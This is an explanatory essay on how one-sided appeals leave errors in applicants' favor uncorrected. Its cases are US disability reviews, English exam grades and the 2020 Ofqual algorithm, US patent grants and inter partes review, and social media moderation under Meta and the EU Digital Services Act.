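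The case for reviewing refusals is stronger on the same numbers. SSA removes about one lasting award for every 110 decisions it reviews. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong award, reviewing refusals at the same cost would do as much good if it found one wrong refusal in every 450 files. Many of the people found this way would have appealed and won anyway. If two-thirds would have, reviewers would need to find one in 150. In the quality office's samples, reviewers disagreed with one in ten of the judges' refusals in 2009 and 2010, and with one in fifty in the partial results for 2011. Those samples came from hearings rather than from state agencies, and disagreement doesn't prove error, but both rates are well above one in 150. If wrong refusals do more harm, as people argue when they say not to worry about wrong awards, SSA has reason to check many more refusals than it does.

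SSA has a budgetary incentive not to look for wrongful refusals. Reversing an award counts as savings, and SSA can tell Congress that each dollar spent on reviews saves twelve, but correcting a refusal counts as a cost. If reviewers found 3,200 people whom the states had wrongly refused, and their benefits cost as much as those SSA avoided paying in 2024, the agency would have to report that its quality program had increased federal spending by more than $900 million.

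## School exam grades in England: marks that were too high

Mistakes in exam marking are easier to measure than mistakes in disability awards, because an exam board can give the same student's answer to many examiners and see how far their marks differ. Some marks are too low and others too high, and a student whose mark is too high has no reason to report it.

Most students in England take GCSE exams at about 16, graded from 9 down to 1. Many then take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects, graded from A* down to E. In both, U means ungraded. Universities make offers that depend on A-level grades, and many college courses require a GCSE grade 4 in English or maths. Four exam boards set and mark the papers, and a government regulator, Ofqual, supervises them.

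### The grade a senior examiner would have given

During marking, the boards mix in answers that senior examiners have already marked, typically about one answer in twenty. Examiners don't know which these are. If an examiner's mark is too far from the senior examiners' mark, the board may guide or retrain the examiner, or stop them from marking. Ofqual calls the senior examiners' mark the "definitive" mark, and the grade that results from it is the definitive grade.

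These checks can also show how often students get the definitive grade, as Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira explained in *Marking consistency metrics* (2018), a study for Ofqual. The researchers used about 16 million comparisons from the summer 2017 exams to measure how far examiners' marks typically fell from the definitive mark on each question. They then combined the results to estimate the typical error for a whole qualification, assuming that errors on different questions were independent.

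Suppose a grade covers marks from 60 to 70, and the mark a student receives varies around the definitive mark with a standard deviation of 4. A student whose definitive mark is 65 has about a 79% chance of getting the right grade. At 62 the chance is 67%, and at 60 it is 49%. Nearly all the wrong grades at 62 are too low. A student at 58 has about the same risk of getting a grade that is too high.

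The probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature one. The probability of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 in every qualification. Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* reports that earlier Ofqual research found a similar pattern, with about 95% for French, 85% for physics and just over 50% for English literature. Maths questions mostly have one right answer, whereas two good examiners can disagree about an essay.

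In physics, examiners were neither harsh nor lenient on average, so grades that were too high should have been about as common as grades that were too low. In one AS history qualification (an AS is smaller than an A level), examiners tended to be lenient.

The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, based the title of *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* on these results. Rhead and colleagues would probably object to "wrong". An essay may deserve either 14 or 15 marks, but the boards record only one definitive mark, so the study counts the other as a disagreement. Rhead and colleagues thought the probabilities would be somewhat higher if they could count every legitimate mark. But some examiners may have remembered the marks for answers they had seen before, which would make marking look more consistent than it was.

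In a 2025 reply to a parliamentary question, Ofqual said its research showed that marking was generally good and comparable with marking in other countries. Even if that is true, many students can still receive a grade that a senior examiner would not have given. According to Sherwood, a critic of the grading system, Ofqual has published figures by subject on how often this happens only once.

### Asking for a review

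A student who thinks a grade is too low can ask for a review, but only through their school or college. The school can ask the exam board to check for clerical errors, review the marking of a paper, or review its moderation of work that the school marked itself. Universities, employers and other applicants can't request these checks, although a grade that is too high may harm them.

A reviewer does not mark the paper afresh. Ofqual (2019) told boards not to replace one legitimate mark with another. A student whose essay got 14 when a senior examiner would have given 16 may therefore keep the 14, if it was defensible. If the reviewer does find an error, the mark and the grade can go down as well as up.

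The latest figures, in Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), cover summer 2025:

| | GCSE | AS and A level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades awarded | 5,661,970 | 864,810 | 6,526,780 |
| Grades challenged | 243,150 | 58,830 | 301,980 |
| Grades raised | 58,500 | 14,130 | 72,630 |
| Grades lowered | 230 | 20 | 250 |

Schools challenged 4.6% of grades. Reviews changed about 24% of those, or 1.1% of all grades, and raised about 290 grades for every one they lowered.

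The pattern was quite different for marks on individual papers. Reviewers raised about 138,000 marks and lowered about 62,000, so roughly three in ten changes were downward. Schools had presumably chosen these papers hoping for higher marks, but reviewers still found many marks that were too high.

Few grades fell, probably because schools choose which grades to challenge. Suppose a grade starts at 60 marks. A student on 59 gains a grade if the mark goes up by one and loses nothing if it falls to 57. A small change can only hurt a student on 60, so she doesn't challenge her mark. The most commonly challenged GCSE grade, with a quarter of all challenges, was a 3, just below the 4 that students need for many courses and jobs.

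### How much of the error reviews can reach

The table compares these reviews with the total error, assuming that half of all wrong grades are too high and half too low, and that every change a reviewer made was correct. The share of wrong grades depends on how strictly error is defined, so the table uses three values, the highest of which is HEPI's one in four.

| Share of all grades that are wrong | Grades too low | Share of these that reviews raised | Grades too high | Share of these that reviews lowered |
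|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 163,000 | 45% | 163,000 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 326,000 | 22% | 326,000 | 0.08% |
| 25% | 816,000 | 9% | 816,000 | 0.03% |

Half of the wrong grades were too high, and these would have remained even if every student with too low a grade had asked for a review and won. With one grade in four wrong, reviews lowered about one in 3,300 of the grades that were too high.

The boards' checks during marking can lead to retraining for examiners who are too generous as well as those who are too harsh. But the checks end before students get their results, and they correct an examiner's later marking more than the marks already given. Some boards also have two examiners mark a sample of answers independently, and one method gives the student the higher mark unless the two marks are too far apart. In 2020 the government applied a similar rule to the whole country.

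### The 2020 algorithm

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the students in each subject.

The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s at A level from 7.7% to 13.9% and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%, according to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020). Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Each grade might have been reasonable for that student, but in a normal year some students have a bad day and get lower grades.

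Ofqual therefore adjusted the results with a statistical model, which Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out step by step. For each grade, the model predicted the share of a school's students who would achieve it or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here *c* is the share who had done so in recent years (three years in the A-level example below). The terms *p* and *q* adjust for students' ability. Ofqual looked up how students across the country with similar GCSE results had done in the subject, then worked out the share expected among the school's past students (*p*) and its 2020 students (*q*). Some students had no usable GCSE record, so *r* reduces the adjustment according to the share who had one.

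Ofqual's example is a school with 35 students taking a subject. In the past, 42.7% of the school's students had achieved a B or better. Its *p* was 38.3%, *q* was 43.7% and *r* was 0.89. The prediction is 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%, or about 17 students, so the top 17 students in the teachers' ranking got at least a B. The same calculation for the other grades gave the top three students an A* and the last student a U. Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall results in line with its predictions, which could move students near a boundary up or down.

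The formula does not include the teachers' grades. If the teachers had given the student ranked 35th a D, the model would still have given that student a U at this stage. If no one at a school had got an A* in three years and its new students were similar to its old ones, the model predicted no A*s, however good the best student was. Ofqual (2020) had also decided not to take account of a school's trend of improvement, because it thought doing so risked being unfair.

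The model was not reliable for small groups, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and past students. This helped independent schools, which often have small classes. About 8% of their A-level entries were in small groups, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges, large state institutions for students over 16. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 points at sixth-form colleges.

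Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results. It found that the model got students' grades right about as often as normal marking produces the definitive grade. However, the test assumed that teachers had ranked their students correctly. In 2020 there were also no exam papers to look at again if a student got the wrong grade, as there are in a normal year.

### Keeping the higher grade

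Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) compares the model's A-level grades with the teachers' grades. The model lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About two-thirds of A-level students had at least one grade lowered.

Students got their A-level results on 13 August. Many had lost university places, and protests followed in London and elsewhere. Protesters objected to the model's reliance on a school's past results and to the advantage for private schools. On 17 August the authorities announced that every student would receive whichever grade was higher, the teachers' or the model's. The same rule applied to GCSE students, who had not yet received their results.

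The rule raised the 281,000 or so A-level grades that the model had lowered and left unchanged the 16,000 that the model had raised, so no one's grade went down. If a teacher had been too generous, the student kept the higher grade.

Choosing the higher of two uncertain estimates makes grades too high more often than too low, even when neither estimate is biased. Suppose two independent estimates of a grade are each right half the time, one grade too low a quarter of the time and one grade too high a quarter of the time. The higher of the two is still right half the time, but it is too high when either estimate is, which happens seven times in 16, and too low only when both are, which happens one time in 16.

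| | Too low | Right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Higher of two estimates | 6% | 50% | 44% |

The teachers' estimates were biased upward, and 97.8% of final A-level grades matched them. Most of the inflation therefore came from using the teachers' grades, and little came from letting students keep the model's grade when it was higher.

A separate exam gives some evidence of the same pattern at GCSE. Each year a sample of students takes the National Reference Test in English and maths a few months before their GCSEs. Ofqual compared how often the test and the GCSE put a student on the same side of a grade boundary. These are the results for the boundary between grades 3 and 4 in English:

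| | GCSE grade lower than the test suggested | Same side of the boundary | GCSE grade higher than the test suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 exams | 7.6% | 76.0% | 16.4% |
| 2020, the model's grades | 7.1% | 77.0% | 15.9% |
| 2020, final grades | 3.9% | 75.7% | 20.4% |

The final grades disagreed with the test about as often as the 2019 exam grades had, but more of the disagreements were now in the student's favor. The test is short, students have little reason to try hard at it, and they may improve before their GCSEs, so a disagreement doesn't prove that a grade was wrong. But those limits also applied in 2019, so they can't easily explain the change.

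### Who paid for the higher grades

Universities make more offers than they have places, because they expect some applicants to miss the required grades. In 2020 far fewer missed them. The number of students who took exactly three A levels and got an A* in each rose from 3,007 in 2019 to 7,754. Under the model it would have been 2,996. Popular universities had more students entitled to a place than they had planned for. The government lifted a temporary cap on student numbers, and some universities asked students to wait a year. Less popular universities could lose students who now qualified for their first choice.

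Holding a place for a student who waited a year also left one fewer for the applicants of 2021. An applicant turned down for that reason would not know it, and even if she did, she could not have challenged someone else's grade. In December 2020, Ofqual said it was working with the university admissions service to give researchers data on how the results related to applications.

Students whose teachers had been strict also lost out. Their grades were no lower than before, but they were now competing with students whose teachers had been more generous. Ofqual said the model's main purpose had been to prevent this. The share of A-level grades at A or above was 17.1 percentage points higher than in 2019 at independent schools and 9.7 points higher at sixth-form colleges. The gap was partly because independent schools have more students close to the top grades. The share of grades at C or above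 rose less at independent schools than at sixth-form colleges.

Anyone who used the grades to compare people also lost information. Roughly 51% of A-level results were a B or better in 2019, and roughly 65% were in 2020. An employer choosing between a 2019 student and a 2020 student with the same grades would have had to know this to be fair to the 2019 student.

Exams were cancelled again in 2021, and teachers set the grades. This time the boards checked some of them without waiting for a complaint. The checks lowered 179 grades and raised 16, according to Ofqual data reported in *Just 195 of 5.7m teacher grades changed after exam board reviews* (Booth, 2021). When boards chose what to check, most changes were downward, whereas almost all the changes that schools requested in 2025 were upward. But the 2021 checks changed too few grades to do much about grade inflation. Grades returned to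 roughly their pre-pandemic level in 2023.

### Why the government may have been right

The students had done nothing wrong. They had not chosen to miss their exams, and they controlled neither the ranking nor their school's past results. Many had met the conditions of a university offer on their teachers' assessment, and term was weeks away. Wrongly losing a place probably hurt a student more than wrongly gaining one hurt anybody else. People cite the same kind of unequal harm to defend generous benefit awards.

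Correcting the grades more accurately would have required evidence about individual students, and there was very little. Many of the 281,000 lowered grades were probably fair, because teachers had been too optimistic overall, but no one could tell which ones. The total was also nearly five times the number of AS and A-level grades that schools challenged in 2025, when reviewers had exam papers to look at. Ofqual offered an exam series in the autumn, which let students show what they could do, but it came too late for many who wanted to start university that year.

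The government could have been less generous without judging each case, for instance by raising no result by more than one grade. That would have made little difference, because 96.4% of the model's grades were within one grade of the teachers'. It could also have kept the model's grades and asked universities to honor offers based on the teachers' grades. This would have protected the meaning of the grades for later users, but universities would still have had too many students, and students whose grades the model had lowered would have had the lower grades on every job application.

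## Patents: wrongful grants that fall on other people

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) grants more than 300,000 a year. A wrongly granted patent harms other people more directly than an exam grade that is too high, which harms other students by using up a university place. The patent's owner can sue a competitor for using something that ought to be free to everyone. The competitor had no part in the decision and may first hear of it from the owner's lawyer.

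### Examination and appeal

A patent examiner checks whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. It must also be something a patent can cover, which rules out laws of nature, and the applicant must explain it well enough for others to make it. If the examiner refuses, the applicant can appeal to a board inside the patent office, and then to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which has heard patent appeals from the whole country since 1982. More often, the applicant files follow-up applications until an examiner agrees.

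When an examiner grants a patent, there is no losing party to appeal. Masur (2011) points out in *Patent Inflation* that the statute mentions appeals only by dissatisfied applicants. Benefit awards are just as one-sided, but a patent, unlike a disability award, gives its owner rights against other people. Masur thought patent law nearly unique in letting people profit from one-sided appeals at the expense of outsiders.

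A competitor sued for infringing a patent can argue that the office should never have granted it, but this seldom happens. In 2010 the office granted more than 1,100 patents for every patent case that the Federal Circuit decided on appeal from the lower courts. The typical decision in a patent suit came 8.6 years after the grant, and no head of the office since 1993 had stayed longer than five years. The office isn't a party to these suits and spends nothing on them. Officials can therefore be embarrassed by a wrongful refusal, but they will usually have left before a court finds that a grant was wrongful, if one ever does.

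### How one-sided appeals could loosen the rule

Critics of the American patent system often complained that the patent office granted many patents that were invalid under the Federal Circuit's own rules, and that the court kept loosening those rules. Some scholars blamed tight budgets, poor management or judges who liked patents. Masur argued that one-sided appeals could produce both problems without any of these causes.

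In his model, applications range from the clearly patentable to the hopeless. The court's precedents set a cutoff, and the office is supposed to refuse everything beyond it. Its officials have reasons to be more lenient. If the court reverses a refusal, their reputations suffer, and even an appeal they win uses up money in an office funded by the fees it collects. A wrongful grant does them almost no harm. They can't grant everything, because Congress, the president and the companies that use the system would object, but they can grant anything the court might plausibly allow.

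Suppose each application has a score for how doubtful it is, the court's cutoff is 60, and examiners' errors in judging the score have a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows how often the office would refuse an application under the court's cutoff and under a more lenient cutoff of 70.

| True score | Under the court's rule | Refused, office cutoff 60 | Refused, office cutoff 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
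| 55 | Valid | 16% | 0.1% |
| 58 | Valid | 34% | 0.8% |
| 62 | Invalid | 66% | 5% |
| 65 | Invalid | 84% | 16% |
| 72 | Invalid | 99% | 66% |

With the lenient cutoff, the office almost never refuses a valid application, so it faces little risk from appeals. It also grants 84% of the applications that score 65, and these grants are all errors in the applicant's favor that no one can appeal.

Nearly all the refusals that reach the court now concern inventions beyond its cutoff. The court usually agrees with the office, cites existing precedent and leaves the law unchanged. But John Allison and Mark Lemley found that individual judges voted in favor of a patent's validity between 33% and 76% of the time. The court normally sits in panels of three, so a refused applicant may get judges who favor patents more than most.

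In a hypothetical court of 12 judges, four would accept an invention that scores 72. The full court would outvote them, but they hold a majority on 52 of the 220 possible three-judge panels, nearly one in four. If such a panel reverses the patent office's refusal and states a new rule, the decision becomes a precedent. The four strictest judges hold a majority on just as many panels. But those panels can refuse the application under existing law, and judges rarely make new law when they can decide a case without it. Random panel assignment therefore mostly moves the law toward granting more patents.

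Once the court's cutoff has moved, say to 62, officials move theirs to 72 to keep the same margin. The applications they then refuse are more far-fetched, and eventually a friendly panel accepts one. Masur expected this "patent inflation" to be slow and irregular. A panel can't overrule an earlier panel, although it can carve out exceptions. If judges keep their own views whatever the precedents say, the loosening stops when the law reaches the second most lenient judge's position, because the most lenient judge then has nobody to form a majority with. If new precedents also change the judges' sense of what is normal in patent law, the loosening may continue.

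He argued that infringement suits would not reverse the loosening of the rule. Companies settle cases whose outcome they can predict, so the patents the court rules on should lie close to its cutoff, on both sides. A 1998 study found that the court had upheld 52% of the patents it ruled on. These cases should loosen the rule about as often as they tighten it.

The office could grant many invalid patents even if the law stayed the same, so Masur's claim about wrong grants doesn't depend on his claim about the drifting rule. If the law does drift, it is harder to say how many grants were wrong, because a patent that was invalid when granted may be valid under the later rule. The office reported from its own random checks that its examiners were highly accurate, but Masur suspected that it was judging them by its own lenient cutoff rather than the court's.

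### The same imbalance in criminal trials

In 1990 the law professor Kate Stith examined the same imbalance in American criminal trials, where only the defendant can appeal a verdict. According to Masur, she argued that the imbalance misleads judges about what a typical case looks like.

One-sided appeals need not push the law in the direction Masur's model predicts. Appeals judges who see only defendants whom a jury has convicted may come to think that most defendants are guilty and that most of the mistakes they complain about made no difference. The rules would then become less favorable to defendants, the side that has the right to appeal. A patent judge who mostly sees far-fetched applications might likewise grow suspicious of applicants. The direction of the distortion depends on whether the occasional precedent or the judges' picture of the ordinary case has more influence.

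### Testing the drifting rule

If Masur was right, most of the rulings that loosened the law should be ones in which the Federal Circuit overturned a refusal. Ouellette (2011), in *What Are the Sources of Patent Inflation?*, read all 324 rulings she could find from 1990, 2000 and 2008 to 2010 on whether an invention qualified for a patent.

Sixty of the rulings were on appeals from refused applications. The court reversed nine of the refusals and vacated another nine, sending those cases back for a new decision. In seven more cases, it overturned or vacated the office's decision to cancel a patent after re-examining it. These 25 rulings made up less than 8% of the total.

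Few of the 25 rulings changed the law. The court had marked five of the nine reversals as not binding on later cases, and no court had cited them. Ouellette's best example of inflation was a ruling on design patents, which protect how an object looks. The court held that an object's "normal and intended use" includes more than its final use, a point she considered minor. Later documents cited the 25 rulings an average of 70 times each, against 149 for the whole set, and the gap remained after she allowed for the age of each ruling. She acknowledged that citations are a rough measure of importance, because an infringement suit often raises more issues and so gives later readers more to cite.

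She also objected that the court that handled these appeals before 1982 heard only from refused applicants, so if one-sided appeals caused inflation, it should have started long before the Federal Circuit existed.

In his 2012 reply, *Inflation Indicators*, Masur argued that he had predicted a small number of reversals, since the patent office grants patents to avoid them. He said the important question was which kind of case moved the law in one direction overall, which can't be settled by counting cases. He also noted that all the judges of the older court sat together, so no case could go to a panel with a lenient majority. In the 12-judge example, the four lenient judges would always have been outnumbered.

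Masur also used Ouellette's own casebook count against her. She had found just over 70 Federal Circuit rulings on patentability in a leading casebook, only ten of which reversed refusals. Masur pointed out that this was 13%, compared with 7.7% of her sample, so the casebook's editors had apparently found reversals unusually important. The gap may be larger than he claimed, because the 7.7% includes vacated refusals and re-examined patents, and outright reversals of refused applications were under 3% of her sample. But ten cases is a small number, and about six in seven of the casebook's rulings were not reversals of refusals.

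Neither Masur nor Ouellette systematically tested the prediction that would separate the two views. Masur expected rules on what qualifies for a patent to loosen, because refused applicants bring those questions to the court. He expected no such trend in rules that arise only in infringement suits, such as those on when a deliberate infringer must pay extra damages. He offered a few examples that fit, and in his reply he complained that Ouellette had not run this test.

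### Another route to a looser rule

Ouellette suggested that the burden of proof in infringement suits might explain the loosening better. An examiner can refuse an application if it is more likely than not to be invalid. Once the office grants a patent, courts presume it is valid, and a challenger must prove otherwise by "clear and convincing evidence". Most federal judges in one survey took that to mean between 70% and 80% certainty.

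Suppose a court must be 75% sure that a patent is invalid before striking it down. The suits with uncertain outcomes then involve patents that are roughly 75% likely to be invalid. When the court upholds one, it upholds a patent that an examiner should have refused, and examiners may then rely on that ruling. Ouellette found only one case among the 324 in which the court set a precedent aside because it came from a proceeding with a different standard of proof. The timing also fits, since the Federal Circuit strengthened the presumption of validity in its early years.

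Masur doubted this. He thought courts rarely take such standards seriously, and that the Federal Circuit would have to apply the higher standard in one case and then forget it had done so in the next. That seems less strange than he suggests, since a later panel may look at what the earlier one allowed and pay little attention to the standard of proof. If Ouellette is right, wrongful grants still loosen the rule, but through the benefit of the doubt that courts give to any granted patent.

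### Did officials fear the court?

Rai (2011), who had worked at the patent office in 2009 and 2010, disputed the assumption that its officials mainly want to avoid reversals. In *Who's Afraid of the Federal Circuit?*, she pointed out that they kept making arguments the Federal Circuit had already rejected. In 1993 the court reversed the office's refusal of a gene patent. The office used much the same reasoning in another gene case and lost again in 1995. It also lost two software cases, in 1989 and 1994, and in the second, senior officials had packed the internal appeals panel to make sure it refused the patent. For several years the office also fought for its examiners' right to rely on common sense in finding an invention obvious, despite what Rai called "excoriating opinions" from the court.

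She described several pressures on the office to refuse patents. A loose rule brings in more applications and therefore more work. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health feared that scientists would need licenses from many owners of patents on gene fragments of unknown function. Under its pressure, the office adopted guidelines in 2001 that let examiners refuse such claims, and the Federal Circuit upheld them in 2005. Information technology companies complained about vague patents, and in 2008 the office's appeals board adopted a stricter test for clarity than the court's. From 1996 the office also opposed the court's position in nine Supreme Court cases and was on the winning side in all of them. Five of those decisions limited patents or made them easier to refuse.

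Masur replied that two defeats on a subject are unremarkable for an office with thousands of examiners, and that the office was already granting many gene and software patents before its second defeat on each subject. Pressure from a powerful agency also fit his account, because he had assumed that officials protect their reputations.

Rai agreed that a significant part of the loosening since 1982 came from the Federal Circuit reversing refusals, which supports his claim that the rule drifts. But in her account the court loosened the rule while the office resisted, which counts against his argument. Those cases reached the court because the office had refused patents it believed were bad. An office that granted everything plausible would have given the court fewer chances to loosen the law on genes and software.

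### Which claim survives

Masur's claim that the patent office errs toward granting has held up. Ouellette did not dispute it, and Rai thought the office's refusals were more likely to be right than its grants. Masur's explanation is less secure, because examiners had little time for each application and some scholars thought examiners' bonuses favored granting. These pressures would produce wrong grants even if officials never thought about the Federal Circuit. The lack of an appeal better explains why wrong grants stand than why examiners make them.

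The rule drifts only some of the time. Reversals of patent refusals helped loosen the law on genes and software, but Supreme Court decisions in 1980 and 1981 had already widened what patents could cover. In 2007 the Supreme Court made it easier to find an invention obvious, and between 2010 and 2014 it narrowed the kinds of invention that qualify. In 2009 the Federal Circuit also abandoned its lenient rule on genes, in a test case the patent office had set up.

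Patent law has changed little since about 2018, even though refused applicants are still the only people who can appeal the outcome of an examination. If this imbalance steadily pushed the rules looser, some effect should be visible by now. Masur could answer that he never ruled out the Supreme Court as a check, and that by about 2018 outsiders had a practical way to challenge granted patents and appeal if they lost.

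### Letting outsiders challenge a patent

Masur's preferred remedy was to let outsiders challenge large numbers of patents and, if they lost, appeal to the Federal Circuit. He insisted on the appeal because a challenge that ended inside the patent office would not change officials' incentive to side with owners. Congress replaced an existing, little-used procedure of this kind with a stronger one in 2011.

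In inter partes review, anyone except the owner can ask the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel a patent because the invention was not new, or was obvious from earlier patents and publications. The office first decides whether to take up the petition (*institute* a review). If it does, both sides present their case to a panel of the board's judges. The challenger has to show that the patent is more likely than not invalid, which is a lower standard of proof than in court. Either side can appeal, although a challenger may have to show a real stake in the result.

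Outsiders used the new procedure far more than the old one. In the year to September 2010, the board received 44 appeals from the old procedure and more than 12,000 from refused applicants. From 2021 to 2023 it resolved about 4,050 challenges to patents, nearly four times the number of patent cases resolved by district courts. In 2023 the Federal Circuit received 433 appeals from the board and 306 from district courts.

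Opponents of the procedure called the board a "death squad" for patents. Lemley, who teaches patent law at Stanford and practices it, answers that the board invalidated 42% of the patents it ruled on from 2012 to 2024, about the same as the courts. This is good evidence that the board was no harsher than the courts, but very little evidence of how many of the patents the board didn't rule on are invalid.

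Challengers mostly attack patents that someone is using against them, and they need a plausible argument that the invention was old or obvious, so the challenged patents should be weaker than average. But the patents that companies fight over are also valuable, and owners have more reason to prepare valuable applications carefully. Many cases settle before a ruling, and the review excludes some defects, such as a poor description of the invention. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear.

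If the board had invalidated a patent in 42% of all the challenges it resolved, it would have invalidated about 570 patents a year. This is an overestimate because some challenges settled. The table compares it with 300,000 grants a year.

| Share of grants that are invalid | Invalid grants per year | Share that the board would cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15,000 | 3.8% |
| 10% | 30,000 | 1.9% |
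| 25% | 75,000 | 0.8% |

Most invalid patents would survive in every row, and the 42% could be the same in all three. The low shares may matter less than they seem, because many patents earn nothing and nobody enforces them, so they do little damage even if they are invalid. Waiting for a challenger directs the board's effort to the patents that companies care about, as in Shavell's argument for relying on appeals.

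### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, new leaders of the patent office began turning away many more petitions without considering whether the patent was valid. The law allows this because it lets the director decline a review. Coke Morgan Stewart, the acting director, started deciding whether to decline separately from the merits. John Squires, who became director that year, then took the whole decision on which petitions to accept away from the board's judges and made it himself.

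The office's figures show how much this changed. They combine inter partes review and post-grant review, a smaller procedure for newly issued patents. Fiscal years begin in October.

| Fiscal year | Petitions accepted | Petitions refused | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 769 | 398 | 66% |
| 2023 | 752 | 375 | 67% |
| 2024 | 740 | 347 | 68% |
| 2025 | about 617 | about 617 | 50% |
| 2026, to June | 314 | 509 | 38% |

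According to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026), the director refused 407 of the 681 petitions he considered on discretionary grounds between October 2025 and June 2026, or about 60%. Lemley puts the rate at nearly 75% for a different period, beginning in February 2025. Of the petitions that went on to a decision on the merits or other grounds, the office accepted 314 and refused 102. If the 407 had been equally strong, about 300 would have gone ahead. They may have been weaker, but the office refused them without determining whether they were.

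Companies are also filing fewer petitions. They filed 395 in those nine months, or about 530 a year. In fiscal 2024 the office decided whether to accept 1,087 petitions, not counting those settled before a decision, so filings have probably fallen by at least half. The acceptance rate was lowest, at 34%, for electrical and computer patents, which account for two-thirds of new petitions.

One reason the office gave was that an owner whose patent has stood for years without a challenge has "settled expectations" and may have relied on the patent when investing. In an October 2025 proposal, which would make challengers give up related arguments in court, it said that repeated and parallel challenges make even sound patents unreliable. Squires also argued that judges who choose which cases to accept and then hear them can appear to have an interest in accepting more. These concerns have some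 substance. Even Masur, who wanted more challenges, warned that companies might use them to delay and harass competitors.

Lemley calls the changes an illegal attempt to abolish a procedure that Congress created. The statute allows a review if the challenger will probably defeat at least one of a patent's claims, the numbered statements of what it covers. But Squires refused a petition because some of the other claims might be valid. The office applied its new policies to petitions filed before the policies existed, and Squires later began accepting and refusing petitions without giving reasons. Lemley thinks the changes mainly help owners of weak patents, who can use the cost of a lawsuit to extract a settlement. An accused company can still argue in court that a patent is invalid, but in 2011 a large infringement case cost each side a median of $5 million, compared with $200,000 for the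 old review procedure, including an appeal.

The settled expectations policy is especially hard to defend as a way of finding errors. According to Lemley, it rules out challenges to patents more than six years old, which make up two-thirds of all patents and nearly three-quarters of those being enforced. Outsiders often have no reason to examine a patent until its owner accuses them of infringement, which can happen many years after the grant. Under the policy, the office counts the lack of an earlier complaint in the patent's favor, even though the people the patent harms may not have known they had anything to complain about.

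### What a right to appeal needs

In inter partes review, competitors contested wrongful grants much as railroads contest their workers' benefits. The board's 42% rate shows that many of the patents companies attacked were bad, at least by the board's standard. For the first time, the Federal Circuit regularly heard from the losing side whether the patent office had decided for or against a patent.

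But the statute makes the director's decision on whether to accept a petition final, so a company ordinarily can't appeal a refusal. If the board cancels a patent, the owner can appeal to the Federal Circuit, but if the director declines to review it, the challenger can usually contest the patent only in an infringement suit. This brings back the imbalance that Masur described, because an official who wants to avoid reversals is again safest when the patent survives. The share of petitions that the office accepted fell from 68% to 38% between 2024 and 2026, although Congress did not change the statute.

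Even at its peak, the procedure depended on a company with enough at stake to pay for a challenge. Like a taxpayer who helps fund wrong benefit awards, a patient who pays more for a drug because of an invalid patent has too little at stake to hire a lawyer. A small firm may read a competitor's patent, assume it is valid and drop a product it was entitled to sell. It never files a petition, and neither the firm nor the patent office learns of the harm.

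## Social media: harmful posts that are left up

Unlike a patent, which a competitor can look up, a social media post may pass through a few hundred feeds in an afternoon and then drop out of sight. Users of Facebook and Instagram produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items in three months of 2025, and Meta, which owns both platforms, removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Leaving a post up is a decision in its author's favor, even if nobody at the company looked at it. When the post breaks the platform's rules, the error harms other people rather than the author.

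Programs make most of these decisions. A *classifier*, trained on posts that people have labeled, estimates how likely a new post is to break a rule. The platform removes the post if the estimate is high enough, and a human moderator may review it if the estimate is uncertain. Everything else stays up unless a user reports it.

Meta created and funds the Oversight Board, a group of 21 human rights experts who review a small number of Meta's decisions. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes both posts that were wrongly removed and harmful posts that were left up. A classifier removed an Instagram picture about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allow them for this purpose and the picture had "Breast Cancer" written on it in Portuguese. Meta's systems left up a Polish post that showed a curtain in the colors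 of the transgender flag and joked about curtains that hang themselves. Meta also did not remove an AI-generated nude image resembling an Indian public figure until the Board took up the case.

The author of the breast cancer post knew it had been removed and had every reason to object. A woman shown in a fake nude image, however, may never see it, because it circulates among people who don't know her. If she does, the Board observed, she has to search for and report every copy or accept that it will spread. A hateful joke in a private group may reach only people who enjoy it, because the people it insults aren't members. A viewer won't report a fake news clip while he believes it; in the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, he has not named the injury. Many people who do recognize a harmful post scroll past it because their own share of the harm is small.

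Complaints to the Oversight Board reflected this difference. In *A Conversation with evelyn douek* (Hendrix, 2022), the law scholar said that, in an early count, 20 people asked the Board to restore their own post for every person who asked it to take down someone else's. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up.

### Rights for authors and for people who report

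The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, gives rights both to people who post and to people who report posts. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons, which names the rule and discloses any use of automation. Anyone can report a post, and the platform must tell them what it decided and how they can contest it. For at least six months after the decision, both the person who posted and the person who reported the post can complain through a free internal system, and the platform may not leave those complaints to software alone. Either can also go to a certified dispute body outside the company, whose decisions do not bind the platform, or to a court.

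The person who reports a post need not be its victim. This is a more generous rule than the one the factory's neighbor faces when she tries to challenge a permit, and it means that a charity can complain on behalf of people who have never seen the post. (The Act's rules on reporting cover content that someone considers illegal. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, treats reports under the platforms' own rules as covered too.)

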